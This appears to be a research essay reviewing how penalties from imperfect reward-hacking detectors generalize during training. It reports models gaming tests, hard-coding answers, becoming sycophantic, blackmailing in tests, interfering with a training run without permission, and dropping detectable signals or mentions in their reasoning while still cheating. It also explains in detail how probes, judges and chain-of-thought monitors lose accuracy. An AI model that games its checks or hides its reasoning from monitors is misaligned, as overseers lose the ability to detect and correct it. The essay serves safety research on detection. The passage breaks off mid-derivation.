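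The same study provides cleaner evidence about bad lessons. A model that learned to exploit the scoring of code became sycophantic in 58.7 per cent of cases, up from 36.2, although nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy. Learning to exploit the scoring of conversations raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. This 24-point increase is larger than the 13-point reduction in code gaming from a defence trained on sycophancy with the help of a detector, but the comparison doesn't establish that bad lessons spread further. The defence had to work against a reward for gaming the tests, whereas nothing in the second domain counteracted the bad lesson.

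### Why a correction can attach to a context

Suppose an agent's tendency to cheat in a setting is the sum of a general weight, which counts everywhere, and a weight specific to that setting. A developer corrects the agent in chat until its tendency to cheat there has fallen by one unit. Many combinations of changes to the two weights would do this, but in a linear model, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which lowers each weight by half a unit. In an agentic setting, where only the change to the general weight counts, the tendency falls by half a unit.

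If the developer makes the same correction separately in $n$ settings, the smallest change lowers the general weight by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

When a correction is trained in three settings, three quarters of it carries over to a new one, and with nine settings, 90 per cent does. As settings are added, adjusting one general weight takes less total change than adjusting many specific ones. This fits the effect of adding tools and varied prompts to Claude's harmlessness training. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that more diverse safety training was effective against misalignment that had survived chat-based safety training.

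Now suppose that the developer corrects the agent only in chat, while rewards in programming tasks keep its tendency to cheat there constant. The smallest change in weights that achieves both lowers the general weight by a third of a unit and the chat weight by two thirds, and raises the programming weight by a third. The contrast between the two settings makes the correction spread less to new ones, where the tendency to cheat falls by only a third of a unit instead of a half.

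Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that good data can also strengthen a bad lesson by providing a contrast. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of reward hacking that all included the same unusual instruction. When the model was given that instruction again, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before fine-tuning. They then trained on a mix of hacking examples and ordinary good answers to similar tasks, which came without the instruction. This raised the misalignment rate to 15.7 per cent when the instruction was present, while the rate with a normal prompt was 4.5 per cent, about the same as before fine-tuning.

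Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the kind of task and the instruction always occur together, so either could account for the bad behaviour. A penalty on large weight changes favours attributing the behaviour to the task, because it is the larger feature. Good answers to the same kind of task rule out that attribution, which leaves the instruction. As this predicts, the contrast worked best when the good data closely resembled the bad. When the good data were mathematics problems, the rate with the instruction was 6.0 per cent, no higher than without any good data.

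They found similar effects in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so the phenomenon doesn't depend on personas or even language. However, the language model experiments used only two small models, and the misalignment rates reported with the instruction are the highest from each run. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression model as a simplified hypothesis.

A developer might add good answers to similar tasks as a correction. In this experiment, such answers left ordinary behaviour unchanged but made it clearer to the model where the bad behaviour belonged. A test with normal prompts would have missed this second effect.

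Models can learn to link a behaviour to incidental patterns in its training data, even when none of that data is deliberately bad. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers combine separate datasets, each aimed at a particular behaviour and each with its own incidental formatting and phrasing. They found resulting failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including cases where a model rejects true facts because of the format of the question. If a correction is added as another dataset with a recognizable style, models could link the correction to that style in the same way. Each new round of training might then fix the situations it covers and leave the underlying tendency in place elsewhere.

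For the coding agent, the relevant context may be the signature itself, because caught and uncaught cheats come from the same problems. Clarke and colleagues found contrasts between such similar examples most effective.

### Changing the reason for a behaviour

A developer can try to change what the model learns from a bad lesson rather than correct it afterwards. Inoculation prompting attempts this by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, it reduced broad misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still learned to hack. They propose that the model learns in pretraining to associate reward hacking with misaligned behaviour generally, and that permission to hack interrupts this association.

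However, part of the benefit may again come from attaching the behaviour to a context. The forum post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that a model can learn to show the bad trait only when the special prompt is present, so it has less need to learn the trait in general. Tests usually omit the prompt, so this would count as a success. Anthropic's study of inoculation prompting in supervised fine-tuning reports that developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and that the technique sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

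Dubiński and colleagues tested for this dependence on context by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the test used the same prompt, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With prompts that had a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning, they saw no misalignment after training on the model's own answers. Including the reasoning behind the training answers also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the original prompt was 18.4 per cent after ordinary off-policy training and 3.1 per cent with the reasoning included.

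These results help explain why inoculation worked well in the production experiment, which used on-policy reinforcement learning with written reasoning throughout. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an off-policy version, in which they added permission to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on them. This did not prevent misalignment, particularly on agentic tests. How widely a lesson spreads therefore seems to depend on whether the stated reason helped produce the behaviour or was added later.

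Corrections also work better when the training data includes reasons. In their work on blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always passed up an unethical way of reaching its goal. The scenarios closely resembled the tests, yet this training lowered the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the researchers had the assistant's answers also discuss the ethical considerations, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and with a larger dataset to about 1 per cent.

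A very different dataset did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It contained only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant never used tools or faced a dilemma of its own, yet the training also reduced misalignment in agentic tests. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for its character, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as without the training.

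The two approaches also differed in how well their effects generalised. Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misalignment on a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training.

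In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers gave two models different written explanations of the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then fine-tuned both on identical examples of those preferences. Each model then applied the values from its own explanation to new subjects, such as art and transport. The same training examples can therefore produce different general lessons, depending on what the model has already learned about the reasons for them.

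A penalty from a detector provides no such explanation, so how broadly the agent generalizes from it may depend on the agent's earlier training. A developer could try to influence this by first teaching the agent why the tests exist, but none of these studies combined such teaching with a penalty from an imperfect detector.

Successfully correcting one behaviour may still leave related ones in place. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for further failures after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on blackmail. In one simulated research project, Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with a training run without permission in 13 of 20 attempts, though it told the team each time. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for scenarios that would produce failures, so this rate doesn't measure how far the earlier correction had spread.

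### How symmetrical the two are

Under the inner-product rule, a small reward and a penalty of the same size have equal and opposite effects. If bad lessons and corrections spread differently, the difference must come from the conditions in which they occur, such as the state of the model, the rest of the training data and the size of the training steps.

Corrections often have an advantage because developers train a model at length to be a helpful assistant, and a few thousand bad examples don't erase that training. *An Emergent Mirage* reports smaller gradients when the model trained on safe advice than when it trained on risky advice, and suggests that the model may have been resisting misalignment. A simpler reading is that the safe answers were closer to what the model would have written anyway. The advantage would be smaller for a coding agent that had cheated through a long reinforcement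 learning run, because there would be much more training to undo.

Other training data tends to help bad lessons spread more widely than corrections. Experiments on emergent misalignment usually include no good examples that would narrow what the model learns. A correction usually covers only some of the settings in which the model has learned to misbehave, and other training may still reward the behaviour elsewhere. Much of the apparent difference in spread could therefore come from comparing bad lessons taught without contrasting examples to corrections taught with them.

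Researchers also judge bad lessons and corrections by different standards, so they would describe the two quite differently even if both had equal reach. If fine-tuning makes 20 per cent of a model's answers misaligned, they call the effect broad, although the other 80 per cent are still acceptable. If a correction then removes 80 per cent of that misalignment, they call it incomplete. This is reasonable for safety, since even rare misbehaviour can do harm.

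None of these studies rewarded and penalized the same behaviour in matched models and compared how far each effect spread. The results from Wang and Kutasov make it unlikely that corrections are inherently narrow, because training on health advice reduced misalignment caused by code, and training on advice to users reduced blackmail by agents. But in both cases the training data demonstrated good behaviour and never rewarded the bad behaviour.

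Penalties from an imperfect detector lack both advantages. The property that the detector measures could separate rewritten tests from stored answers, although the boundary between chat and agentic work, which limited the safety training of MacDiarmid and colleagues, would not. Detectors differ greatly in how easily a model can change the measured property alone.

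## Detectors whose signal can be dropped while the behaviour stays

### A test for separability

A signature is separable if the agent in a flagged run could change the signal the detector responds to while still committing the misbehaviour and earning the same reward. If every change to that signal would end the misbehaviour or forfeit the reward, the agent can avoid the penalty only by stopping.

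Some signatures are part of the act. An agent can't rewrite the tests without leaving a test file that differs from the original. Others only accompany the act. For example, a program that returns stored answers may contain a comment describing them, but it would run the same without it.

Whether a signal can be dropped while the behaviour stays also depends on how broadly one defines the misbehaviour. An agent can't rewrite the tests without changing the test file, but it can easily cheat in other ways, such as storing answers. If it switches to storing answers, the developer needs a detector that covers this different act. An agent that only changes its wording is still doing the same thing, so the developer needs a better detector for the original act.

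For a probe, the test is whether the model could write exactly the same cheating program with different activations. It probably could if the probe reads leftover information that the model doesn't use to produce the cheat, but this is less clear if the probe reads a feature that helps produce it.

Training will not necessarily remove a detector's signal just because the misbehaviour can occur without it. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of errors in the automatic verifiers used for reinforcement learning, calls a verifier's error exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A telltale comment is easy to leave out by chance, but a particular shift in the activations may not be.

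### One environment and several detectors

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of detectors because it uses each one to penalize the same model in the same environment. The model, Qwen3-8B, solves competitive programming problems in up to three rounds and receives the visible test results after each round. In the reinforcement learning experiments it can't edit the tests, so it cheats by hard-coding the expected outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases. These are the stored answers of the running example.

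A run earns a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the detector's score (between 0 and 1) times a penalty weight, which is 10 in the main comparison. A judge model, GPT-5.4, labels the passing solutions as honest or cheating, using information about how each program behaves on some hidden tests. Its labels don't affect the reward, so cheating is measured independently of the detector used in training. Without a penalty, between 82 and 91 per cent of passing solutions were cheats.

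Jiang and colleagues trained against these detectors, among others:

- a word-frequency detector, which reads the words and word pairs in the final files
- a detector that reads seven properties of the solution, such as how many of the expected outputs it contains as written-out values and whether it reads its input at all
- a detector that adds 15 properties of any edits to the test file, for 22 in total
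- HackTrace, which reads the activations that the model computes while it writes the program
- a self-report probe, which shows the model the finished files, adds a question about whether it answered truthfully and the reply "Yes", and reads the activations at that point

The table gives each detector's AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) before and after the model trained against it. The cheating rate is the share of passing solutions that cheat, measured on problems outside the training set and averaged over repeated runs.

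| Detector in the penalty | AUC before | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 | AUC, steps 121–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.97 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 0.14 |
| Seven solution properties | 0.98 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 0.99 |
| All 22 properties | 0.97 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.98 |
| HackTrace | 1.00 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.89 |
| Self-report probe | 1.00 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.91 |

The word-frequency detector and the 22-property detector started out about equally accurate but had opposite results. On the model's own passing training runs, the word-frequency detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so by the end it usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheats. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing training attempts. The word-frequency detector scored 339 of the 344 late cheats as probably honest, while HackTrace, which was not part of the penalty, flagged 96 per cent of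 them.

The comments explain the difference fairly well. In the data collected before this training, 93 per cent of the cheating solutions to problems with fixed tests named the shortcut in a comment, so wording was a good guide to cheating. The late cheating solutions mostly had no comments, but they still contained the expected outputs. The seven-property detector, applied afterwards, had an AUC of 0.96 on the same runs. A program that returns stored answers usually has to contain them, so their presence is nearly part of the cheating itself.

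The evasion was uneven, though, with most of the late cheats coming from a few of the repeated runs. On problems outside the training set, 13 to 14 per cent of passing solutions were cheats, and the average over runs in the table has a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 48 per cent. The experiment shows that this detector can fail badly, but provides little evidence of how often it would.

The 22-property detector's success shouldn't be credited to the 15 properties it adds. They all describe test edits, and the model couldn't edit the tests in these experiments, so they were constant. The two detectors of file properties could differ only in how they weighted the same seven properties, and their early cheating rates have overlapping intervals. The safer conclusion is that both held up much better than word frequency over longer training.

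A detector's robustness depends more on whether the model can change the signal and still cheat than on whether the detector reads internal activity or text. The 22-property detector reads only the finished files, yet cheating stayed as low with it as with the self-report probe, which reads internal activity.

#### Honest work and unseen kinds of cheating

The penalties replaced much of the cheating with honest solutions. At penalty weights of 2 and 10, HackTrace reduced the cheating share to 1–5 per cent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 to 27–32 per cent of attempts. Only 16–17 per cent of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, so many of the honest solutions that passed the visible tests were still wrong.

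An earlier version of the self-report probe, which Jiang and colleagues fitted before they finished labelling the data, caused a different failure. Late in the first 120 steps, its penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 2 points, twice the reward for passing, compared with 0.05 points for HackTrace. In ten runs continued to step 360, the share of attempts with an empty solution file rose to 90 per cent, and both cheating and honest work almost disappeared. The probe refitted on the complete labels didn't have this effect, and honest passes stayed at 26 per cent. A low cheating rate therefore needs to be read together with the rate of honest success.

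Jiang and colleagues fitted several versions of HackTrace almost entirely on examples of test tampering, then measured how well each detected hard-coded answers on problems with fixed tests. A version that averages over the eight most suspicious tokens had an AUC of 0.96, while one that uses only the last token had 0.59, not far above chance. The two kinds of cheating seem to share some internal signal, but detecting it depends heavily on which tokens the detector uses. The detector's generalization doesn't establish that penalizing test tampering would reduce hard-coding.

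#### Cheating with permission

The prompts limit how far these findings apply to ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and for problems with fixed tests they added that recognizing the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. When they removed this permission, cheating on problems with fixed tests fell from 22 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. On problems with editable tests, removing it made little difference, and the model still cheated in 19.5 per cent of attempts.

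A model that has permission to cheat has little reason to disguise it, which may be why so many comments named the shortcut. The experiments on inoculation prompting also suggest that permission changes what a model learns from cheating. The detectors carried over reasonably well to the neutral prompt. Without retraining, they caught 70 to 87 per cent of the model's 37 cheats under that prompt, at a threshold that had given 1 per cent false alarms on the main test data. But Jiang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on only one model and didn't repeat it under the neutral prompt.

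### Random and systematic misses

A detector can also miss cheats for reasons the model can't learn. If it catches 90 per cent of cheats and misses the rest by chance, no change in wording, code or activations makes a miss more likely. The signature then isn't separable, even though the detector is imperfect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using verifiers that reward correct answers to arithmetic problems. They compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on the problem and the model's output. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a detector missing a cheat, and rejecting a correct answer corresponds to a false alarm.

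Moderate random errors by the verifier slowed training but hardly affected the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed training, because the model learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100 per cent by about step 50. The model then received the full reward for nearly everything, and its accuracy stopped improving.

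The outcome also depended on which signal the verifier accepted, because even a single word can bring a whole style of answering with it. In two other tests, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing correct arithmetic and reached a plateau. With "python", it began to write code with invented results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

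Egashira and colleagues found that the verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers, and one pattern of errors caused a collapse while a similar pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. A catch rate measured before training likewise doesn't predict how training will turn out.

#### How much random error training can tolerate

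For random errors, a developer can calculate what the detector has to achieve. Let $c$ be its catch rate, $q$ the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake, and $\lambda$ the penalty for a flag. Let $g$ be how much more a cheat earns than an honest attempt, on average, before any penalties. A cheat loses $\lambda c$ to penalties on average and an honest attempt loses $\lambda q$, so cheating earns less than honest work if

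$$\lambda\,(c - q) > g$$

The difference $c-q$ is known as Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* derives that, when the verifier's verdict is the whole reward, random errors shrink the training signal by this factor, so training still moves in the right direction as long as the index is positive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the two error rates during training, which improved reasoning under both artificial and real verifier errors. A detector that only subtracts a penalty has a harder task, because it must also overcome the extra reward $g$.

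Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a realistic case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in which it could replace the function that tests its program. The prompt did not encourage this. The model received 3 points for passing and 0.5 for a program that compiles, and lost 3 points for being flagged. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

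The researchers simulated imperfect detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. The simulated detectors, with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, suppressed reward hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Most runs with the real detectors still ended in reward hacking.

Wong and colleagues use expected reward to explain the results for the simulated detectors. Around the time hacking usually took over, the model solved about 35 per cent of problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned about 1.55 points on average before penalties, and a successful hack earned 3.5. With the 90 per cent detector, the averages after penalties were about 1.25 for honest attempts and 0.8 for hacks, so honest attempts earned more.

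In terms of the formula, $g$ is 1.95 and $\lambda$ is 3, so $c-q$ has to exceed 0.65. The error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training allow a comparison:

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged | $c-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accuracy | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accuracy | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Judge model (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on other kinds of deception | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |

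By this measure, the 90 per cent detector had a large advantage over both real ones. The judge was slightly below the threshold and the probe far below it, so hacking would have been worthwhile even if all their errors had been random. The 70 per cent detector is a fairer comparison, since its $c-q$ is similar to the probe's and much lower than the judge's. It did at least as well as both, which is better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. However, the formula doesn't predict that the 70 per cent detector would stop hacking at this penalty, so matching the real detectors was not a demanding test.

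#### The toy model without private features

The toy model leads to the same condition. If misses are random, nothing inside the model distinguishes a caught cheat from an uncaught one. The private features have strength $b = 0$, the two cheats overlap completely, and the earlier condition for uncaught cheating to fall reduces to

$$cP > (1-c)\,r$$

This means that cheating earns less than honest work on average, which is also the explanation Wong and colleagues give. The catch rate doesn't decline during training either, because the gap between the caught and uncaught scores grows in proportion to $b^2$. There is therefore no rebound like the one in the toy model when $b$ is positive.

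The explanations lead to different predictions when the detector consistently misses certain kinds of cheating. The average reward for cheating then depends on the current mixture of cheats, and training can shift that mixture towards the ones the detector misses. The simulated detectors make random errors, which training can't exploit in this way, so they test what happens when there is only one kind of cheating and not whether different kinds share features.

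### How real detectors lost the signal

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a probe can stop detecting a hack. In semantic evasion, the model writes different text, which the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the same text scores lower than before.

To tell these apart, they passed the trained model's outputs through the original model and applied the probe to its activations. A low score means the text itself evades the probe. Representation drift, the difference between the trained and original models' scores on the same text, measures the change in activations. It is close to the extra term in the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues kept at zero by freezing layers.

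In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations shifted only after hacking had become common. Someone who examined only the final model could miss this order. The activations shifted even though the probe only contributed a number to the reward and no gradients were computed through it. The shift was mostly confined to the probed layer and a nearby one. A signature read from internal activity can therefore still be separated from the misbehaviour, even without the direct optimization that williawa warns about.

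Judge models lost accuracy too. In three runs for which Wong and colleagues report the change, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent. Three other judges not used in the training lost 30 to 34 per cent on the same outputs, so a second judge may miss many of the same hacks as the first. The hacks that the original judge missed tended to come with somewhat more explanatory text, although it was instructed not to trust the model's explanations. The individual correlations were weak, so no single property of the text explains much of the loss.

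More capable judges held up better during training, even though all had performed similarly beforehand. The model solved 19.4 per cent of test problems after training with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7 per cent after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

#### Probes trained on the same task

A probe trained on hacks from the same programming environment did much better than the one trained on other deception. Wong and colleagues collected these hacks from three runs without a detector. They then used the new probe as a penalty in repeats of those three runs and in seven runs with new random seeds. The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, and hacking didn't take over in any of the three repeats.

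The repeated runs showed no representation drift, but in the runs with new seeds, the probe's score on the same text fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the 0.24 drop for the probe trained on other deception. The new runs thus behaved well while the detector lost some of its ability to recognize hacks. Collecting examples from an identical earlier run would rarely be practical, since a developer would have to train everything twice.

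This probe's high accuracy may be enough to explain the good behaviour, even if the probe is not especially robust. Before training, it caught 92 per cent of hacks and flagged about 5 per cent of honest runs, a difference of about 0.87, well above the 0.65 calculated earlier. The experiment also used an easier set of problems, on which honest work gets a higher reward.

A detector can lose its signal even when the model never misbehaves. In one run, a sensitive version of the probe trained on other deception initially flagged about 60 per cent of outputs, all of them false positives. Hacking never appeared, but drift grew until the probe flagged almost nothing. By then, its catch rate on a fixed set of hacks from other models had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. The penalty had lowered the probe's scores for real hacks as well as for honest work. This is only one run, but the model's visible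 behaviour would not have revealed the change.

### How large the penalty should be

The penalty has to outweigh the reward for cheating. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, it did not when the penalty's weight was small and the training set included problems with deliberately wrong tests, which no honest solution can pass. At a weight of 0.5, a cheat that HackTrace had detected still received a reward of about 0.56, while a failed attempt received about −0.08. On other problems, cheating reached 81 per cent of passing solutions in the first 120 steps and 95 per cent in longer training.

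HackTrace ranked cheats above honest solutions almost perfectly throughout those longer runs. The model cheated openly because the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty. A developer who saw only the cheating rate might replace the detector when they needed to increase the penalty.

At a weight of 1, the outcome depended on the detector and the length of training. Under HackTrace, the cheating rate was 30 per cent in the first 120 steps and zero in the runs that continued to steps 260–360. With the earlier self-report probe, half of the passing solutions were still cheats at that stage. This may be partly because a recognized cheat kept only 0.11 points of reward under HackTrace, compared with 0.33 under the probe. But the reward for cheating can't explain everything, because at a weight of 0.5 the model cheated more under HackTrace than under the probe, even though HackTrace deducted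 more from each cheat. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result.

Larger penalties also increase the pressure to lose the signature. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, the detector's threshold and whether the penalty grew gradually with the detector's score. The larger the average penalty was early in training relative to the rest of the reward, the fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the more the activations drifted away from the probe (−0.24, where a negative drift means lower scores). With weak penalties, the model learned to hack despite them and had no need to evade the detector first.

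At the highest weight, with a penalty that grew gradually with the score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into responses that made no real attempt at the problem. Even honest answers lost points in this set-up, and the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution. Such collapses were rare overall, at 12 of 670 runs, but they resemble the empty files in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The toy model does not include this danger when the penalty is raised until uncaught cheating falls, because its detector never flags honest work.

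#### Filtering instead of penalizing

A developer can also leave flagged runs out of the update instead of penalizing them. When Wong and colleagues did this with a probe, the activations didn't drift, because there was no penalty to avoid by lowering the probe's score. Some runs still ended in hacking, through outputs that the probe had misjudged from the start. Filtering with a judge didn't help.

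In the toy model, filtering removes the penalty term $-cPa^2$, which also discouraged uncaught cheats through shared features. Filtering puts less pressure on the detector than penalising does, but uncaught cheats are still rewarded, so it depends much more on catching nearly every cheat.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, filter by a signal closely related to spread. Their detector, GRIFT, computes the gradient that would make each response more likely, compresses it, and sorts the responses into two groups by the similarity of their compressed gradients. A strong language model then reads 16 examples from each group to identify which group contains the hacks. By the inner-product rule, training on one response would most affect the responses with similar gradients.

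The researchers tested GRIFT on models that could exploit answers hidden in the prompts of mathematics and programming problems. Surface features such as response length didn't separate hacks from honest answers, but GRIFT usually did. The researchers then fine-tuned a partly trained model on the responses that GRIFT had kept. In programming, accuracy on prompts with the loophole, which reflects how much the model hacks, fell from 49.5 to 32.8 per cent. In mathematics it rose slightly, from 42.0 to 45.7 per cent, although genuine accuracy improved in both subjects. GRIFT sorted one batch of responses before this fine-tuning, and no reward depended on its classifications. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model penalised for detected hacks could change its gradients and keep hacking.

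Wong and colleagues combined several of these measures in two further environments. In the first, a medical chatbot learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Combining a lower detection threshold and easier questions with either a probe used as a filter or a more capable judge reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the second, a model learned to invent facts in biographies. A more capable judge with a lower threshold suppressed this behaviour, but a probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. That probe caught 68 per cent of invented biographies in its training data and about 30 per cent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

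### Labels for attempts and for successes

The way a developer labels training examples can also leave a gap in a detector. Suppose an agent rewrites a test to make its program pass, but makes a mistake and the program still fails. If the developer labels only successful cheats as misbehaviour, this run becomes an example of acceptable behaviour. The detector may then learn to look for success as well as cheating, and so miss attempts that fail.

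Jiang and colleagues used problems with editable tests to compare detectors trained on attempted cheats with detectors trained only on successful ones. Detectors trained on attempts recognized attempts with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. Those trained only on successes had an AUC of 0.13 to 0.65, and most of them scored attempts lower than honest runs. Successful cheats were rare in this setting, so these detectors had far fewer positive examples, but most of the gap remained when both kinds were trained on the same number of positive examples from the same problems. The gap was much smaller on problems with fixed tests, where cheats usually succeed.

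Removing every successful hack from the training data may not stop a model from learning to hack. Wong and colleagues did this using the correct labels, which amounts to a detector with no errors, yet hacking still took over in 4 of 10 runs. They counted an attempt as a hack only if the model replaced the test function, passed its own test and failed the real one. When the model replaced the function but also solved the problem, the attempt stayed in the training data with its full reward and reinforced the habit of replacing the function.

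Such a run has most of the features of a hack, and in the toy model, rewarding it would strengthen the feature it shares with a hack. Filtering added no penalty to counteract this. If the detector had labelled any attempt to replace the function, it would have covered these runs too, and the model could have avoided it only by leaving the function alone.

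## Penalties on what a model writes about its own behaviour

A reasoning model that cheats by rewriting a test file often writes out its plan first. A detector can read this plan, and a developer can penalize it. But the plan and the command that changes the file are separate outputs, so the model can stop writing the plan and still change the file, unless it needs to write the plan in order to cheat.

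Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this signature in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Detectors that read the reasoning caught frontier models' reward hacks on coding tasks with high reliability, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). But using such a detector in training can produce reasoning that still contains the bad behaviour in a form the detector can't recognize, according to the summary of the OpenAI result in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026). Baker and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing only the final output, with detectors that never see the reasoning.

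### Dropping the mention or dropping the hack

A small calculation helps explain when a penalty on written plans reduces cheating and when it only silences it. Suppose the coding agent cheats with probability $p$ and mentions the cheat in its reasoning with probability $m$. A cheat earns $g$ more than honest work on average, and a mention costs $\lambda$. Compared with always working honestly, the agent's average reward is

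$$J = p\,(g - \lambda m)$$

Treat cheating and mentioning as two independent settings, with log-odds $u$ and $v$ (the logarithm of the odds that the agent does each). A gradient step then changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta u \propto p(1-p)(g - \lambda m), \qquad \Delta v \propto -\lambda\, p\, m(1-m)$$

Whenever the agent cheats and sometimes mentions it, the second expression is negative, so mentions become rarer. Cheating becomes rarer only while $m$ is above $g/\lambda$. The catch rate falls as in the earlier case, with the mention as the private feature of caught cheats.

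The calculation also gives the relative speed of the two changes, which depends heavily on how many cheats the agent leaves unmentioned at the start. With the coding agent's numbers, $p = 0.4$, $g = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, if the agent mentions 99 per cent of its cheats, its log-odds of cheating fall about 30 times as fast as its log-odds of mentioning. If it mentions 89 per cent, the ratio is 2.4. At 70 per cent, mentions fall faster than cheating, and below 50 per cent the cheating increases.

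### Google's accidental penalty

Google published a case of this in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while characteristics of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

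The 61 per cent drop is in vocabulary. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell much less, from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent. If hacking rose by the same 26 per cent as suspicious characteristics, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 46 of those would be silent, up from 11, and 80 would be mentioned, down from 89, a fall of only a tenth. The rest of the drop in vocabulary might come from briefer mentions, or from honest runs in which the model stopped discussing hacks it wasn't going to attempt.

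A developer counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while hacking increased. But the model still mentioned most of its hacks in its reasoning at the end, so a detector applied to that reasoning would have kept much of its value.

Google also had a comparable run from after it stopped showing the grader the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. But the comparison covers only what the model wrote about hacking, so it doesn't show whether the penalty slowed or sped up the growth in hacking itself.

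Google's stated policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use them to find and repair flawed training environments, according to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the safety report by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that patching loopholes in this way could still act like evolution across successive training runs. Developers would close the loopholes that models write about, while those that models exploit without mentioning them would stay open and keep earning reward. Mowshowitz thinks such uses have so far not applied enough optimization to do meaningful damage.

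### Penalties on the final output alone

Penalizing only a model's final outputs may still change its reasoning. Drori and colleagues found that penalizing a property of the output also suppressed that property in the reasoning, although no detector used in training was applied to the reasoning. They call this feedback spillover. The advice to penalize only final outputs assumes that it does not happen.

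The policy gradient contains two routes by which it can happen. Let the model write reasoning $z$ and then an output $y$ for task $x$. The task reward is $r$, and the penalty $\lambda d$ depends only on the output. Leaving out the baseline, the update is

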